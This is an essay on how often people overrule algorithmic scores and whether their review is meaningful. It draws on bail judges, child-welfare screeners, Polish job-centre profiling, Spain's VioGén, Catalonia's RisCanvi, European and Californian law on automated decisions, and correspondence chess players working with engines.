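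Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of the same people, 12 of whom missed court or were arrested again. Nobody knows what the other ten people on the algorithm's list would have done, because the judge kept them in jail. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 12 to 22, which might be better or worse than the judge's 16.

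In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have detained, and the outcomes of those cases show how such people behave when released.

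Suppose that, among defendants with risk scores below a certain cutoff, judges who release 80% see 14% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 16%. If we extend the line to a judge who releases all of them, we get 18%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below the cutoff, as the algorithm would.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cutoffs, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff that would release the same share of defendants as the judge did. Judges therefore do worse than the algorithm only if they choose the wrong people to release, not because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers.

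### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges overruled 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. They detained about 17% of defendants, and the algorithm would have detained about 16%. The overrides therefore changed which defendants were detained much more than they changed the number detained.

On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Around 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split between judges in the version accepted by the Review of Economic Studies.

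Good and bad judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have used override rates to tell which judges were good. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a report that gave the score, the recommendation and other details, such as a full description of the charges or a note about mental illness. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors, including race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to some weak predictors of misconduct, such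 as an out-of-state address.

The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of their other defendants. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate about 12 percentage points lower two work periods later. The better judges showed no such drop.

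The 90% figure depends heavily on the extrapolation. If we assume nothing about the people in jail, the data are compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues tried several other ways of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct, and their results barely changed. But most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which ones are good, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm couldn't use this method to choose them.

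### The Dane County trial

Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner and the lawyers could see the assessment in only half of the hearings, chosen at random. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found modest changes in commissioners' decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the assessment and 58% when the commissioner could not. But the assessment made no detectable difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. With the assessment, 28% of defendants had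 new criminal activity, compared with 27% without it.

The latest published analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data. It counts two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from somebody who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to somebody who was then arrested again.

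Randomisation lets us compare decisions with and without the score even though some outcomes are missing. In a hypothetical example, two random groups of 100 defendants each include the same unknown number, N, who would behave well on a signature bond. The commissioner gives such bonds to 57 of them in the first group, with the score, and to 60 in the second, without it. The commissioner therefore demands unnecessary bail from N − 57 people in the first group and N − 60 in the second, a difference of three whatever N is. We can count the other kind of mistake directly, because we see who misbehaves after getting a signature bond.

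By this method, seeing the score did not significantly improve the commissioner's decisions. No defendant's bail in the trial was set by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results when comparing the score alone with the commissioner. Even so, using the score alone would clearly have led to unnecessary bail more often than the commissioner's decisions did. By their estimates, the commissioner's decisions are preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

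The study in the mid-Atlantic city addressed a different question, which may be why its result looks like the opposite of this one. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations as they were, and these were stricter than the commissioner's decisions. In the hearings without the score, the tool would have recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner required it in 25%. The score might have looked better with a more lenient cutoff, but the tool might also be weaker. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times.

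Griffin and colleagues suggest another reason why the score changed so little. They estimate that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, and that the rest would have behaved the same whatever the commissioner decided. If so, even a perfect score could not have reduced crime much by changing bail decisions.

The trial also shows that most of the commissioner's agreement with the score's recommendation would have happened without the score's influence. The case counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint show that the commissioner agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% of cases without seeing it.

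The override rates from all four places are below. In the last row, the commissioner decided against a recommendation without knowing what it was.

| Place | Lenient recommendations overruled | Strict recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (median judge) | about 63% | – |
| Virginia (median judge) | about 60% | – |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Dane County, score shown | 11% | 48% |
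| Dane County, score hidden | 15% | 57% |

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on judges and AI, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what we know about how judges respond to such advice.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Overruling a score can help a great deal when the score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied child-welfare call screeners, who decide whether a report about a family should lead to a visit from a social worker. The screeners saw a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some of the scores incorrect. The study compared the scores they saw with the scores the system should have shown.

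The screeners were less likely to follow the faulty scores. When a score was too low, they were more likely to send a social worker anyway, who often found that the family needed help. Among visited families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score was too low were accepted for services, compared with 21% across all visits after the tool was introduced.

Visits also became somewhat better targeted after the tool arrived. The share that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes at the agency might explain part of this. The selective labels problem applies here too, because we don't know what social workers would have found in the families they never visited. Whether a family needs services is also partly the social worker's own judgment.

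The screeners only had to notice when a score didn't fit what they knew about the family, not predict harm better than the algorithm in general. By the arithmetic of overruling, a less accurate reviewer can help most in these cases, because the algorithm is unusually unreliable in them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as similar reasons for letting judges override a score. It adds that people may see a human decision as more legitimate, even if it is less accurate.

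### Why judges kept overruling

One reason is that judges know things the score leaves out. In Dane County they hear from both lawyers, and even a short written report can mention an illness or a threat to a witness. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city used such information well. Most of their colleagues had the same reports and did worse than the algorithm, so having more information was not enough. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also cites a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, which found that a simple rule with a few cues could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. Judges may believe they are weighing many details when only a few affect the result.

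Judges also get little feedback that would correct them. A judge may well hear about it if a released defendant commits a crime, but nothing reveals the mistake if the judge detains somebody who would have behaved well. A judge who is too quick to detain could therefore go on for years without noticing.

The public sees the same one-sided evidence, and in 2018, 29 states elected their trial judges. Stevenson and Doleac describe a common belief that a judge loses votes if a released defendant commits a crime, while few voters notice if the judge jails someone harmless. Earlier research they cite found that judges give harsher sentences as an election approaches. By contrast, the governor appoints judges in New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk scores. Both governors in that period supported the reform.

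Fear of blame explains why judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected so many lenient recommendations, but not why judges in the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County rejected about half of the strict ones. Releasing a high-risk defendant against the tool's advice is the decision most likely to end in a scandal. Those judges may have thought the tool was too strict, or had good reasons in particular cases.

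The public scrutiny that comes with elections can also make judges follow an algorithm more closely. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to accept recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their acceptance rate returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges' decisions had not become noticeably better.

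Albright's later results in Kentucky suggest that a lenient recommendation can protect judges in a similar way. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. The recommendation then changes the decision by making a mistake less damaging to the judge, even if it adds no new information about the defendant. So if overrides become rarer after a court adds recommendations to its scores, judges may have come to trust the tool more, or they may just be following it because doing so reduces the blame they would face for a mistake.

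## European officials, automated scores and the legal test of a real decision

American judges often overruled their risk scores. Officials in Poland, Spain and Catalonia could also overrule their automated scores, but rarely did. Polish job centres changed about 0.6% of the profiles a computer assigned to unemployed people. Spanish police keep about 95% of the risk scores for victims of domestic violence. Prison staff in Catalonia have reportedly disagreed with their scores about 3% of the time.

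European law gives people extra protection when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out whether an official who approves nearly every automated score is really making the decision.

### How Poland sorted unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Profile I, for those with the best prospects, gave access mainly to job placement, though counsellors could offer more in justified cases. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile III, who seemed furthest from finding work, could join only special programmes or outsourced services, which hardly existed in practice.

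The computer questionnaire had 24 questions. The software took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person for the other 16 and chose each answer from a fixed list. The software scored each answer from 0 to 8 points and added up the points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it. It then weighted the two totals and compared them with fixed cut-offs.

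Under the law, the help in each profile was supposed to suit the person's needs. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses internal documents to show that the labour ministry instead designed the formula to split people in the proportions officials wanted. Officials adjusted it on pilot data until it did so, and later changed the proportions without telling the public. The ministry expected that change to affect hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had analysed what the people in each profile needed or estimated their chances of finding a job.

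| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Revised target | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Share of unemployed people, as reported in January 2018 | 2% | 65% | 33% |

The last row comes from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). It differs so much from the targets partly because the economy was improving, and people with good prospects tend to find work and leave the register.

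The profile was therefore closer to a way of rationing money than to a forecast. When a bail judge releases someone, later events can show that the risk score was too low. Identifying when a Polish counsellor should have overruled the computer is much harder, because the ministry never defined a correct profile independently of the formula's result.

### The price of changing a profile

Counsellors could accept the software's profile without explanation, but had to type in a justification if they chose another one. They saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records.

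Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, take the override rate of 0.58%, or about one profile in 172, from a letter that the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Both figures can be true because the average counsellor had 234 unemployed clients in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is only one or two people. Many counsellors evidently knew how to change a profile but almost never did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing later research, put the share of changed profiles below 4%, so the exact rate is uncertain but low on either figure.

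Counsellors had little time to form their own view. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office was processing 60 to 70 people a day soon after profiling began.

Counsellors also had reasons to leave people in profile III. They might see someone in profile II once a week, but someone in profile III only twice a year. One counsellor told the researchers it was "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of the people in profile III. Job centres earned bonuses for getting people into work, so moving a difficult case into profile II meant more effort and probably worse results.

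In its handbook, the ministry encouraged counsellors to override the profile in one situation, when a person's attitude didn't match their answers. This mainly guarded against people who lied to get more help, and it did little for people the formula had misjudged.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a reviewer approves bad proposals because finding out the facts takes effort. For Polish counsellors, refusing also took effort, even when they already knew the facts. A counsellor could think a profile was wrong and still accept it to avoid writing a justification that the ministry might question. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, notes that earlier research on oversight focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. She finds that in the Polish system, policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped what counsellors did. Training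 counsellors to resist automation bias would not have given them more time or removed the extra paperwork.

### Influence that the override rate misses

Counsellors could also affect the profile through the answers they entered. One question was about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless client, some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure homeless clients were placed in profile III, whatever the computer calculated.

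According to HIIG, many counsellors treated the tool's result as final, while others saw it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The questionnaire eventually circulated online, and some claimants gave answers that would put them in profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them, as Flaszyńska (2020) describes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*.

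So counsellors had more real authority than the figure of 0.58% suggests, but they used it where nobody could check it. An official override left a written reason, but the unemployed person did not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and there was no separate appeal against the profile.

### How the Polish system ended

The digital rights group Panoptykon campaigned against profiling and convinced Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, as GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) recounts. In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules. It ruled that an act of parliament, rather than a ministerial regulation, had to set out which personal data job centres could use. Weak review played no part in this reasoning,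 and the Tribunal rejected the complaint about the lack of an appeal.

On the same day the Tribunal sent parliament a list of other defects, in *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018). One was that the law had never settled whether the computer's profile was binding or whether staff could correct it. Counsellors' formal authority to correct any of the millions of profiles came only from the software and the ministry's handbook.

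The government abolished profiling from 15 June 2019. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Flaszyńska writes that profiling had become a routine procedure. The questionnaire remains as an optional aid, and its two scales are calculated the same way, but counsellors no longer have to produce a score, and the result doesn't rule out any kind of help.

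### Spain's VioGén

Spain has used the VioGén software since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports abuse by a partner or former partner is in danger of further violence. A police officer asks her a fixed list of questions and enters the answers, and the software returns a risk level. The protection she gets depends on that level. San Martín Segura (2023) describes the method as actuarial, meaning it estimates risk from factors that were associated with violence in earlier cases.

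Officers can raise the risk level if they think it is too low. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit of the system, reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. According to a summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database, they raise the level in the other 5%, and do so less often when they feel overworked. A higher level means more work for the police, so a busy officer has a practical reason to accept a low one.

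The 95% acceptance rate may overstate how often officers agree with the score, because they cannot lower the level. An officer who thinks it is too high has to leave it alone, and this counts as acceptance. The restriction makes some sense, because a level that is too low could lead to a woman's death, while one that is too high mostly wastes police time. But it also prevents a direct comparison between VioGén's override rate and those of systems where officials can change a score in both directions.

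The Interior Ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations since 2007, according to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database. The interviews are too few to show how most women experience the system. But the ministry had turned down Eticas's offers to audit VioGén from the inside for free, and it could use its own database to count how often officers change a score. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

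Several women or children have died in cases that VioGén had rated as low risk, and some officers follow the software blindly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. About 600,000 cases had gone through VioGén by January 2020, and even an excellent score would put some future victims in a low category, so these deaths alone don't show that the score is bad. AlgorithmWatch also found that hardly anyone thought women would be safer without the system.

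The state can be liable when police fail to protect someone, even if the officer followed the software's risk assessment. In 2020 Spain's National High Court ordered the Interior Ministry to compensate the family of a woman whose husband killed her soon after she asked the Civil Guard for help and was assessed as being at no appreciable risk.

In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul, as The New York Times reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version, VioGén 2, no longer has the "no appreciable risk" level, so the lowest result is now "low". Victims' organisations had long argued that going to the police is itself dangerous, because abusers may see it as a challenge. The higher minimum applies to everyone, without an officer having to notice that a score is wrong. However, a woman in extreme danger whom the software rates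 as low risk still needs an officer to raise the level.

### Catalonia's RisCanvi

In 2009, Catalan prisons introduced RisCanvi, which estimates several risks for each prisoner, including violent reoffending and failure to return from leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff rate the prisoner on up to 43 items, using interviews and files, and a formula turns their ratings into a risk level. Staff can change the level if they give reasons. The result informs decisions about leave and parole, which also involve a prison board and often a judge. With so many people involved, it is hard to say who should be held responsible for a mistaken release.

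The reported disagreement of about 3% is hard to interpret because the people who review the score also supply its inputs. A psychologist who considers a prisoner dangerous will probably rate him as more impulsive and hostile, which will tend to produce a score that matches her view. As in Poland, a professional's judgment can shape the result before there is a score to overrule. The figure also covers only how staff respond to RisCanvi, so it would not include a judge's decision to refuse parole to a prisoner with a low score.

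### When the law counts a decision as human

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions and include safeguards. The safeguards usually include people's right to have a person intervene, to state their case, and to contest the decision.

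EU data protection authorities do not read "solely" in Article 22 so literally that an organisation could escape the rule by having a clerk click "approve". In guidelines quoted by *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), they state that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Courts don't have to follow these guidelines, and the consultation notes that the meaning of "meaningful" is still not fully settled.

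SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused credit to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

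The Court was worried about a gap in people's protection. The company that knows how the score works could say that it makes no decisions, while the lender that does might be unable to explain the score. The Court closed this gap by looking at how much the score determines the outcome, regardless of who formally makes the final decision.

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", but its ruling makes a low override rate legally important, even though such a rate can't show that a review is careless. This is less unfair than it sounds, because a finding that Article 22 applies requires the company to qualify for one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards, without implying that the score is wrong.

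In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the platforms Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's part was more than symbolic.

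The drivers could not have known what happened inside Uber's review team, so they would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that the review was a formality. After this ruling, a company that relies on human review should expect to produce evidence of what its reviewers did, and a job description won't be enough.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation whether certain kinds of involvement qualify. The act also allows more automated decisions than EU law does, as long as people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain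 for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, says most companies will have to comply by December 2027 and complains that nobody explains exactly how.

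The act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so it could well cover VioGén. Spanish officers can already raise a score, but Article 26 might help those who are too busy to do so, if regulators interpret the word "support" in it to include enough time.

### Rules outside Europe

California's privacy regulators have written one of the most precise tests. Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, a business can claim human involvement in a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems for important decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The requirement to analyse the output is unusual because it concerns what the reviewer does in each case.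 A well-trained manager with full authority would still fail this requirement by approving a list of dismissals without reading it.

Several Asian countries have passed or proposed broader rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of high-impact AI to arrange human supervision. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by somebody with the authority and competence to overrule the machine, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. The same article says that Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans people from obstructing or disabling the means of human control over AI, and suggests that a company might break this law simply by letting its reviewers' judgment decline. That seems a stretch. The ban would clearly cover removing a stop button, but reviewers who have grown careless still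 have the means to intervene.

### Would any of these tests have caught the Polish clerks?

Article 22 took effect only twelve days before the Constitutional Tribunal's ruling, though an older Polish law had a similar rule. Poland's data protection authority told the Tribunal that the profiling law did not prevent a job centre from relying on the computer alone, and that it lacked the safeguards this would require. But nobody had to decide whether the counsellors' reviews were real, because the Tribunal ruled against the system on other grounds.

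If a court had faced that question, the government could have argued that a profile was not a decision. The speaker of the lower house and the prosecutor general both told the Tribunal that profiling was a technical step that came before any decision about a particular kind of help. The SCHUFA ruling would have made this argument much harder to sustain, because counsellors who later considered requests for training did more than draw strongly on the profile. Profile III ruled out regular training before the counsellor had considered anything else.

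The government would have had a better argument if it had said that counsellors were involved in the decisions. They met each person, asked the questions, chose the answers, and could change the result. But somebody who types a loan applicant's income into a computer doesn't decide whether to grant the loan, and a counsellor who recorded answers and accepted the profile did little more. Under the EU guidelines, those profiles would probably count as automated. The profiles are harder to classify when counsellors chose answers to reach a particular one, since they did influence the result. A court that judged each profile separately might find that only some were human decisions, even though the files would look the same.

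Under the Amsterdam court's approach, the job centres would have had to resolve this uncertainty by showing what counsellors contributed. The software required a written reason only when somebody changed a profile. For the other 99.4% of profiles, the job centres could have offered little beyond ticked boxes and an interview time of about five minutes. This would probably have been the hardest test for the Polish system to pass.

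A court applying the British test would have had to weigh the same facts and would certainly have noticed how much depended on profiling. The stricter British limits might also have applied, because the questionnaire took a person's disability into account. California's rules cover businesses, not job centres, but their wording fits the Polish case well. The counsellors had authority, but they probably could not interpret the result properly. The ministry kept the formula secret until a court ordered its release in 2016.

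The AI Act might not have applied, because it isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and Polish officials had set the points and cut-offs themselves. A government could therefore fall outside Article 14 by using a cruder formula, even if its clerks followed it just as closely. If the act did apply, the ministry could point out that its software already let counsellors override the result. The question would then be whether they could use the override in practice, given four minutes, a secret formula and a warning on the screen.

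For the unemployed, the main benefit of a ruling under Article 22 would have been the right to contest a profile, which Polish law did not clearly give them. The value of that right would have depended on who reviewed the profile. A different official with half an hour and a copy of the formula might have found the mistakes, but the same counsellor, with another 60 people to see that day, would probably have confirmed the profile.

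## Correspondence chess after engines surpassed players

Players of correspondence chess, who send each other their moves through a server, have 50 days for every ten moves, whereas the Polish counsellors had about five minutes for each interview. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, lets players consult books, databases and *engines*, programs that analyse a position and suggest moves. No other person may help them, except teammates in team events. Under ICCF's rules (2026), "players must decide their own moves", so an engine's suggestion has no effect unless the player sends it.

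The player has complete formal authority over which move to play and plenty of time to decide. Twenty years ago, a good player could use that authority to improve on the engine's choices. In the two latest world championship finals, nobody has yet won a game through better play, and it is unclear whether the player's choice still adds anything.

### When people still improved the engines

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could use a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

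From 2005 to 2008, eight online *freestyle chess* tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their success to a better method of working with the machines. Many of their opponents understood chess far better than they did, so the pair contributed mostly through how they queried the engines and compared the results.

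One tournament can't show that freestyle teams, in which humans used engines, were generally better than engines alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing without human help in the same years, using a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge every move. Freestyle teams took 42 of the top 50 places and 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice. They did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the average size of their errors.

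The engines' good error scores came from one group of matches, in which they had more time per game than the freestyle teams. In an earlier version of the study, Regan had used an engine closely related to the one many teams had played with, which could have made the teams look better than they were, so he switched to Stockfish 4. Freestyle teams could also run several engines on several computers, so their lead in matching moves may partly reflect better equipment.

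### The champion's shrinking margin

Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence chess world championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* give the results of two finals played when engines were already common. Each champion in the table played 16 games.

| Final | Started | Champion's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
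| 5th | 1965 | 12 |
| 24th | 2009 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 1 (ten players tied) |

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd final, describes what a player could still add in the middle of this period in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game he reached a position from a 2014 book on the opening. The book and the engines of the time recommended castling because it led to an endgame in which White was a pawn ahead, but Black could hold that endgame by blocking the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame, and won on move 77. He was right to overrule the engines, which couldn't calculate far enough ahead to find this win.

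He described another of his ideas as "human inspired and computer confirmed". He proposed the move and the engine checked it, which reverses the roles in most of the reviews described so far. Checking a human idea with an engine can expose a mistake before it does any damage, a protection the player loses by simply overruling the engine.

Engines built on neural networks have since become much stronger. Edwards ran his old games through these engines and found serious errors in almost every game. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked and a plan can take dozens of moves.

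Edwards tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force Osipov's pawn forward, one square at a time, until it no longer protected the rest of the position. Forcing a single step took almost 40 moves, in a sequence that "no computer would consider or find", according to Edwards, who is quoted in the forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. He may well have found something the engines missed, but the result doesn't show whether he did, because an engine might have drawn the game too.

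His two wins in that final are even weaker evidence. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com, 119 of the 136 games were draws, and one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of the other 17. Bock seems to have forfeited most of these, because they stopped suddenly in positions that were perfectly good for him. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that one of Edwards's wins was against the player who forfeited, and that the other followed his opponent's trivial blunder, which Edwards calls a clerical error. The opponent had apparently entered the wrong move on the server, so human control affected that game only by introducing the mistake that lost it.

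Four of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock had a winner. The Spectator counts only one of these as an ordinary win, the game in which Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop and outplayed Thomas Schwetlick.

### The 33rd and 34th finals

While the 33rd final was still going on, a player on the chess site Lichess reported in a forum thread called *ELO rating* that it had produced 126 draws and no wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the official result. The final ended in August 2025 with the same 126 draws and ten wins, all against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who had died during the tournament. The ten players who received these wins shared the title.

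The other six players also drew every game. They missed the title because their games with Dronov had presumably ended before he died, while the ten champions were evidently still playing theirs.

ICCF has since changed the rule. From 2026, if a player in an individual event dies after making at least one move, adjudicators generally decide the unfinished games, unless the player had already lost a game on time. If adjudicators had judged all ten of Dronov's games drawn, all 17 players would have tied.

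The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because ICCF could not find 17 qualified players who wanted to take part. By 23 August 2026, 54% of its 105 games (about 57) had finished, all drawn, according to Tani's 2026 report. The remaining games could still produce a winner, especially since players often agree to a draw early when neither side has any chances. If they don't, the final may have no champion, because the 2026 rules require more wins than losses for first place in a world championship event.

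Wins are rare at lower levels too. The Lichess player counted 136 draws and one win in the 2024 Candidates' Tournament, the stage before the final. The loser of that game played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. Another player in the thread found that, in a loss from a different qualifying event, even a weak engine immediately identified the losing move as a blunder. He concluded that the human had lost by interfering with the engine. Alternatively, the loser might have typed in the wrong move, as in Edwards's game. Either way, the engine alone would probably have avoided the loss.

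### What players say they still contribute

Many players believe they are still useful. One contributor to the Lichess thread thinks human guidance is essential in the opening, because engines can't calculate far enough ahead with so many pieces on the board. A player can also study an opponent's old games and steer towards positions that the opponent has handled badly. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly for this reason.

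Players also manage the analysis. An engine can spend an hour or a week on a position, and the player decides which positions get the extra time. If two engines disagree, the player can explore both suggestions more deeply before choosing. If an engine rates several moves as equal, the player can pick the one hardest to answer, although this matters less when the opponent also has an engine.

In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a discussion among American players, Alex Relyea argues that long games should favour people because an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a person can improve a lot. But the extra time helps only if the person finds a better move than the engine, and a weak player who improves a lot may still play far worse than the engine.

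Sceptics reply that more computing would do the same job. A program could analyse five moves on five machines instead of asking a person which one deserves a week of analysis. It could also compare two engines' suggestions by playing out thousands of games from each.

Some of Edwards's own evidence supports the sceptics. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he attributes Russia's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad, a team event, mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. He partly attributes his win over the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov to the same cause, but he also credits a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game, so it is hard to say how much his own idea contributed. Computing power can't explain everything, since three of the ten players who shared the 33rd title were Russian.

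### What a draw can hide

A high draw rate does not prove the sceptics right, because both sides in these games have a human. If all the finalists contribute equally useful ideas, their contributions will cancel out and the games will still be drawn. The players may also be preventing losses. Suppose an engine without a skilled operator would lose one game in 20 to a finalist and draw the rest. We would never see those losses in a tournament where every engine has a skilled operator.

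Chess itself also limits how much skill anyone can show. Most experts believe the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so when an opponent's engine makes almost none, even a brilliant human partner can't turn many draws into wins.

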